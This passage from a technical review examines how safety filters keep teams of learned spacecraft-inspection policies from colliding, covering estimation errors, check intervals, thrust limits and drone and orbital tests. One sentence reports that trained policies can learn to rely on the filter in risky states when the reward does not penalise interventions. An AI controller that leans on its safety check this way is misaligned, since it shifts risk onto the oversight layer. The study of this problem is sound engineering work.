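|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | each neighbour supplies its share of the braking | each neighbour drifts until its turn |
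| A neighbour loses its thrusters | the pair may be unable to stop in time | the neighbour stays on a drift that the team has already checked |
| A neighbour burns without notice | the filter reacts at its next check, about a second later | the deputy may not check again until its next burn |
| Several neighbours are close | their constraints may conflict | cancelling the burn satisfies all of them |

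The barrier column describes the separation constraint alone. In 2023, Dunlap and colleagues combined that constraint with passive safety between deputies, which requires them to stay safely apart if they drift without thrust for the next 500 seconds.

The shield's assumption is more realistic for small spacecraft that sometimes shut down without warning, because a deputy in safe mode coasts, as its neighbours have planned for. The deputies also need one another's states mainly when they plan a burn, whereas a barrier filter needs them at every step. The shield is vulnerable to unannounced burns, such as those from a stuck thruster or a deputy that acts out of turn. Each deputy could recheck its drift whenever it detects a change in a neighbour's path, but cancelling its own next burn might then no longer be enough to keep it safe.

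The shield is also much narrower. It enforces no limits on speed, temperature or fuel, and no rule about pointing the camera at the Sun. It does not keep the deputy near the chief either, since drifting away for good counts as safe. A deputy whose orbit is 10 m larger than the chief's falls a kilometre behind in about eleven orbits. The policy has to prevent this drift, which it cannot do if the thrusters fail.

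## What must hold in orbit for the filter's guarantee to hold

The safety proof for a barrier filter applies to a mathematical model in which the filter has the exact position of every deputy and corrects commands continuously, and the thrusters deliver the commanded thrust. No real spacecraft meets these conditions exactly, so a designer needs to know how much error the filter can tolerate and what trade-offs are needed to allow for it.

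If the filter makes an error, the policy may not compensate for it. Hobbs and colleagues report that policies trained with a filter can learn to depend on it in risky states unless the reward encourages safe behaviour, for instance by penalising each filter intervention. The reward in the December 2024 study has no such penalty.

### Errors in position and velocity

Suppose two deputies appear to be 20 m apart, centre to centre. With exact data, the separation barrier lets them close at up to 1.77 m/s. But suppose each position could be wrong by 1 m along the line between them, and each velocity by 0.05 m/s. The true gap between the collision spheres could then be 8 m instead of 10 m, which lowers the limit to 1.58 m/s. The deputies could also be closing 0.1 m/s faster than they appear to be, so the filter must keep the measured closing speed below 1.48 m/s.

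A late message lowers the limit further. If the neighbour's last report is τ seconds old, a deputy can estimate the neighbour's present position by assuming that it has coasted since. But the neighbour may have been thrusting towards the deputy at its full acceleration a, which is 1/12 m/s². Ignoring orbital effects, the highest safe value for the estimated closing speed is

$$\sqrt{4a_{max}\left(8-0.05\,\tau-\tfrac12 a\tau^2\right)}-0.1-a\tau$$

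| Age of the neighbour's last report | Highest safe estimated closing speed |
|---|---|
| current | 1.48 m/s |
| 2 s | 1.29 m/s |
| 5 s | 0.93 m/s |
| 10 s | 0.09 m/s |

These figures are conservative, since a neighbour with a working filter would rarely thrust towards another deputy for that long. Still, a few lost messages in a row would rule out a fast approach.

Passive safety is much more sensitive to velocity errors, because the filter predicts 500 seconds of drift. An error of 0.01 m/s in the relative velocity of two deputies shifts the predicted distance between them by up to about 5 m. When two deputies are 20 m apart along the direction of travel, the 2023 rule limits their head-on approach speed to 0.03 m/s, so the error is a third of the limit.

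A position error can also make the separation barrier's formula unusable. If the measured distance between two deputies is less than 10 m, the formula contains the square root of a negative number, and the software needs a separate rule for that case.

Parikh and colleagues address uncertain positions in their 2025 study of small servicing modules. Each module measures its distance to radio transceivers on a mothership and combines the results with gyroscope readings in a Kalman filter, a standard method that produces an estimate of the state and a measure of its uncertainty. The safety filter then enlarges the module's radius by

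$$\eta=\xi\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+\sigma_z^2}$$

where the σ terms are the standard deviations of the estimated position along each axis, and ξ is a constant that the designer chooses. For a pair of modules, the required separation grows by the sum of the two buffers. The buffers shrink again when the estimates improve.

The same method would considerably restrict the motion of inspection deputies with poor position estimates. With a standard deviation of 0.5 m on each axis and ξ = 3, each deputy gets a buffer of 2.6 m. These buffers shrink the 10 m gap in the example to 4.8 m and lower the speed limit from 1.77 to 1.22 m/s.

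Parikh and colleagues acknowledge that the filter loses its guarantee when it works from estimates. They claim only that the buffer leads to fewer collisions than using the estimates without one. The true error can exceed the buffer. The buffer also does not account for velocity errors, even though the high-order barrier they use depends on velocity.

In 500 simulated tests of the method, two modules moved to new places on a tumbling satellite. At least one module broke a safety constraint in 12 of the runs (2.4%). In the worst violation between modules, their centres came within about 11 cm of each other, when the required minimum was 17 cm. The modules are 10 cm cubes, and the 17 cm limit comes from spheres drawn around them, so they might not have touched.

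The failure rate does not apply to teams with learned policies, because the modules followed planned paths with a conventional controller. Parikh and colleagues report no matching runs with exact positions, so some of the 12 failures may have had another cause.

### Between one correction and the next

The theory assumes that the filter acts continuously, but the December 2024 filter acts once a second. The policy issues a command only every 10 seconds, which does not weaken the guarantee, but Dunlap and colleagues warn that running the filter that slowly can cause violations.

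The earlier example of a deputy and a wall shows why. At 24 m from the wall and 1 m/s, the filter permits 0.70 N of thrust towards the wall. That command is safe at first, but a continuous filter would start reducing it immediately. If the filter checks only every 10 seconds and the deputy holds the same thrust between checks, it leaves the safe set after about 8.5 seconds. At the next check, it is 11.1 m from the wall and moving at 1.58 m/s, above the greatest safe speed there of 1.36 m/s. Even with full braking from then on, it hits the wall at about 0.8 m/s. If the filter updates the command every second, the deputy stays in the safe set.

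Some evidence from a single deputy suggests that one second is short enough. In a June 2024 study, Dunlap and colleagues ran a trained policy with the same two rates and counted how often it broke any constraint.

| Constraint | Policy trained and run without a filter | Policy trained and run with a filter |
|---|---|---|
| Any constraint | 4.736% of time steps | 0.215% |
| Distance to the chief | 0.144% | 0 |
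| Passive safety against the chief | 0.989% | 0 |
| Speed limit near the chief | 4.242% | 0.001% |
| Camera pointing at the Sun | 0.496% | 0 |
| Velocity along each axis | 0 | 0.061–0.079% |
| Temperature | 0 | 0.007% |

With the filter on, the spacecraft violated constraints for about 7 seconds in an average flight of 3,264 seconds. Dunlap and colleagues attribute these violations to conflicting constraints, which the slack variables allow the filter to relax, and not to the time between corrections. The study had only one deputy, so it does not test the separation barrier between deputies, where both spacecraft can change course between checks.

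Another option is to build the time step into the barrier. Van Wijk, Dunlap and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Spacecraft Inspection via Deep Reinforcement Learning and Discrete Control Barrier Functions*, did this for a single learned deputy. A discrete barrier function typically requires

$$h(x_{k+1})\ \ge\ (1-\gamma)\,h(x_k), \qquad 0<\gamma\le 1$$

where x_k is the state at check k. The filter predicts the state at the next check and requires h to keep at least a fixed fraction of its present value. If h starts out non-negative, it is then non-negative at every check. The exact solution of the Clohessy-Wiltshire equations makes the prediction easy. However, a deputy's distance from the chief after a step is not a linear function of its thrust, so the optimization may no longer be a quadratic program.

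Van Wijk and colleagues ran eight experiments, with each constraint alone, all of them together, and no constraints. The policy completed the inspection while obeying the constraints. The filter also helped the policy learn in fewer steps, though some constraints increased fuel use.

A discrete barrier guarantees safety only at the checks. If the only rule is that two deputies must be at least 10 m apart, and they pass each other at a relative speed of 2 m/s, then with a check every 10 seconds their paths could put them 10 m apart at two consecutive checks and still make them collide in between. With a check every second, they could come at most about 5 cm too close, which the designer could cover by adding 5 cm to the required separation.

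In *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems*, Breeden, Garg and Panagou (2021) derive stricter conditions that keep the state safe throughout each interval in which the command is held constant. These conditions are linear in the command, so a quadratic program can include them. In a simulated spacecraft turn, the controller finished the manoeuvre with these conditions but not with older, more conservative ones. The December 2024 filter instead uses the continuous-time condition, with no added margin, and relies on its one-second step being short.

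### Thrust, orbit and shape

The filter also assumes that the thrusters can produce any force up to 1 N and hold it. In their June 2024 study, Dunlap and colleagues note that thrusters of this strength are usually chemical and fire in separate pulses. They suggest that high-power electric propulsion could provide continuous thrust in the future. But an electric thruster would need more than 10 kW to produce 1 N, and the solar panels in their model supply about 45 W.

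Pulses should be an acceptable substitute for continuous thrust in most corrections. A thruster can replace 0.30 N of braking over one second with 1 N for 0.3 seconds, which leaves the deputy about a centimetre from where continuous braking would have put it. A much weaker thruster would be a bigger problem. The servicing modules of Parikh and colleagues use 0.025 N thrusters, which would accelerate a 12 kg deputy at 0.002 m/s². The natural acceleration at the 2023 study's maximum range and speed is more than twice that, so the deputy might not be able to brake.

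Even a small loss of thrust matters at the edge of the safe set. Suppose two deputies are closing at 1.77 m/s across a 10 m gap, and their thrusters deliver 10% less than their rated force. At full braking, they are still closing at about 0.35 m/s when the gap reaches zero. Designing the barrier for the weaker thrust would prevent this and lower the speed limit only to 1.67 m/s.

Breeden and Panagou use a more general form of this precaution in *Guaranteed Safe Spacecraft Docking with Control Barrier Functions* (2021). Their barrier keeps a spacecraft safe under any disturbance up to a chosen size, and their controller still guarantees docking in finite time. They tested the method in simulations of an asteroid landing and a docking in low Earth orbit. The filter has to allow for the worst disturbance at every moment, which confines the spacecraft to a smaller part of the safe set even when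 the actual disturbances are small.

Errors in the orbit model matter less for a filter that checks the state every second. Suppose the chief's orbit has an eccentricity of 0.01 instead of being circular, so its height varies by about 145 km. At the lowest point of the orbit, the circular model gets the natural acceleration of a deputy at rest 100 m above the chief wrong by about 0.00001 m/s², one eight-thousandth of the acceleration from thrust. This would hardly affect the barriers based on stopping distance, but the 500-second drift prediction would be off by one or two metres, so passive safety needs a margin.

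The studies model the chief and the deputies as spheres. This is safe if each sphere encloses the whole spacecraft, including its panels and antennas, but it can keep inspectors unnecessarily far from a long, thin target. Parikh and colleagues model their satellite as an ellipsoid 4 m long and 1 m across, and a sphere around it would have 16 times the volume. They also found that a barrier function corrected too strongly near this ellipsoid and often pushed a module far off its path, so they used barrier functions only to keep modules from hitting each other. To avoid the satellite, they used a method based on its actual shape.

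The last assumption about motion is that the chief does not manoeuvre. A working satellite might fire its thrusters during an inspection, and a burn of 0.1 m/s would put every deputy about 50 m from its predicted position relative to the chief after 500 seconds. The distances between deputies would not change, but several deputies could be on a collision course with the chief. An operator who controls the chief can switch off its thrusters for the inspection. For an uncooperative satellite, the filter would need an upper bound on the chief's acceleration.

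### The drone experiments

In May 2024, Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues tested a learned policy and a filter in the STARS programme's drone laboratory, where a quadrotor flies a scaled-down version of a deputy's path inside a cage (*Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection*, 2024). Each experiment had only one deputy, so none enforced a pairwise constraint.

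The filter enforced six constraints, which were a minimum distance of 10 m from the chief, a maximum range of 1,000 m, the speed limit near the chief, and a velocity limit along each of the three axes. It did not enforce passive safety or the Sun rule. In every experiment, the controller and filter first worked from a simulated state, and the drone followed the resulting path. In three experiments, the researchers then repeated the flight, feeding the drone's measured position and velocity back to the controller and filter.

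| Experiment | Controller | Filter | State used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | learned policy | off | simulated, then measured |
| 2 | conventional controller aimed at the chief | on | simulated, then measured |
| 3 | same learned policy as in experiment 1 | on | simulated, then measured |
| 4 | learned policy that also observes the Sun and the uninspected points | off | simulated |
| 5 | best policy without those observations | on | simulated |
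| 6 | best policy with those observations | on | simulated |

Only one of the nine flights therefore combined a learned policy, an active filter and measured data.

The second experiment tests the filter most clearly. With simulated data, the filter stopped the simulated deputy 10 m from the chief, although the drone following it went slightly inside that limit. The simulation included the uneven gravity caused by the Earth's equatorial bulge, so the result is also modest evidence that the filter's simpler orbit model is good enough. With measured data, both the simulated deputy and the drone crossed the limit. They then settled around 10 m instead of continuing towards the chief, because a barrier condition also pushes the state back once it has left the safe set.

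In the third experiment, the filter often slowed the deputy to keep it within the speed limits. With simulated data, this reduced delta-v by 10 m/s, but the deputy missed some of the points. With measured data, the noise pushed the path towards the cage wall, and the laboratory's own safety filter had to intervene. This also happened in the first experiment, where the noise also made the policy's thrust commands jump back and forth.

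The scaling makes these measured flights a harsh test. In the first three experiments, 1.5 cm in the laboratory represents 1 m in space, so a 5 cm wobble by a drone corresponds to a jump of more than 3 m by a deputy. The policy and filter also ran at least 2.5 times per simulated second, more often than in the later team study. The violation is therefore good evidence that the filter needs a margin for measurement errors, but it does not show how large that margin should be in orbit. Dunlap and colleagues suggest a barrier designed for disturbances, like Breeden and Panagou's, and leave tests with several vehicles to future work.

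### Hardware tests in the years since

In January 2025, Hobbs and colleagues described the drone laboratory as a facility for multi-satellite tests and discussed timing tests of the policy and filter on spacecraft processors.

The November 2026 survey *Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft and Space-Mission Autonomy* covers 203 papers, with literature up to October 2026. Only three report results from orbit, and two of those describe the same flight demonstration. Four more rely mainly on physical test facilities, and five on hardware connected to a simulation in a closed loop.

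In one of the two flight demonstrations, a learned policy turned the small satellite InnoCube with its reaction wheels. All seven attempts ended within 1 degree of the target on each axis, compared with three of seven for the satellite's conventional controller. The other demonstration used Astrobee, a free-flying robot inside the International Space Station. Its first attempt to return to its dock triggered a safe recovery. An operator then started a second attempt, which succeeded. In a separate half-metre undocking manoeuvre, the robot stopped short but still met the success criteria.

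These flights show that a learned policy can control real hardware in orbit. Neither involved a team of spacecraft, so they provide no evidence on whether a filter can keep several learned deputies apart.

The survey also describes two laboratory tests. In one, a learned planner chose moves for a single module of a reconfigurable satellite after a safety check had removed the forbidden ones. In the other, eight craft floated on cushions of air and flew in formation. The design had included a learned policy, but during the test the craft followed paths that the researchers had computed beforehand.
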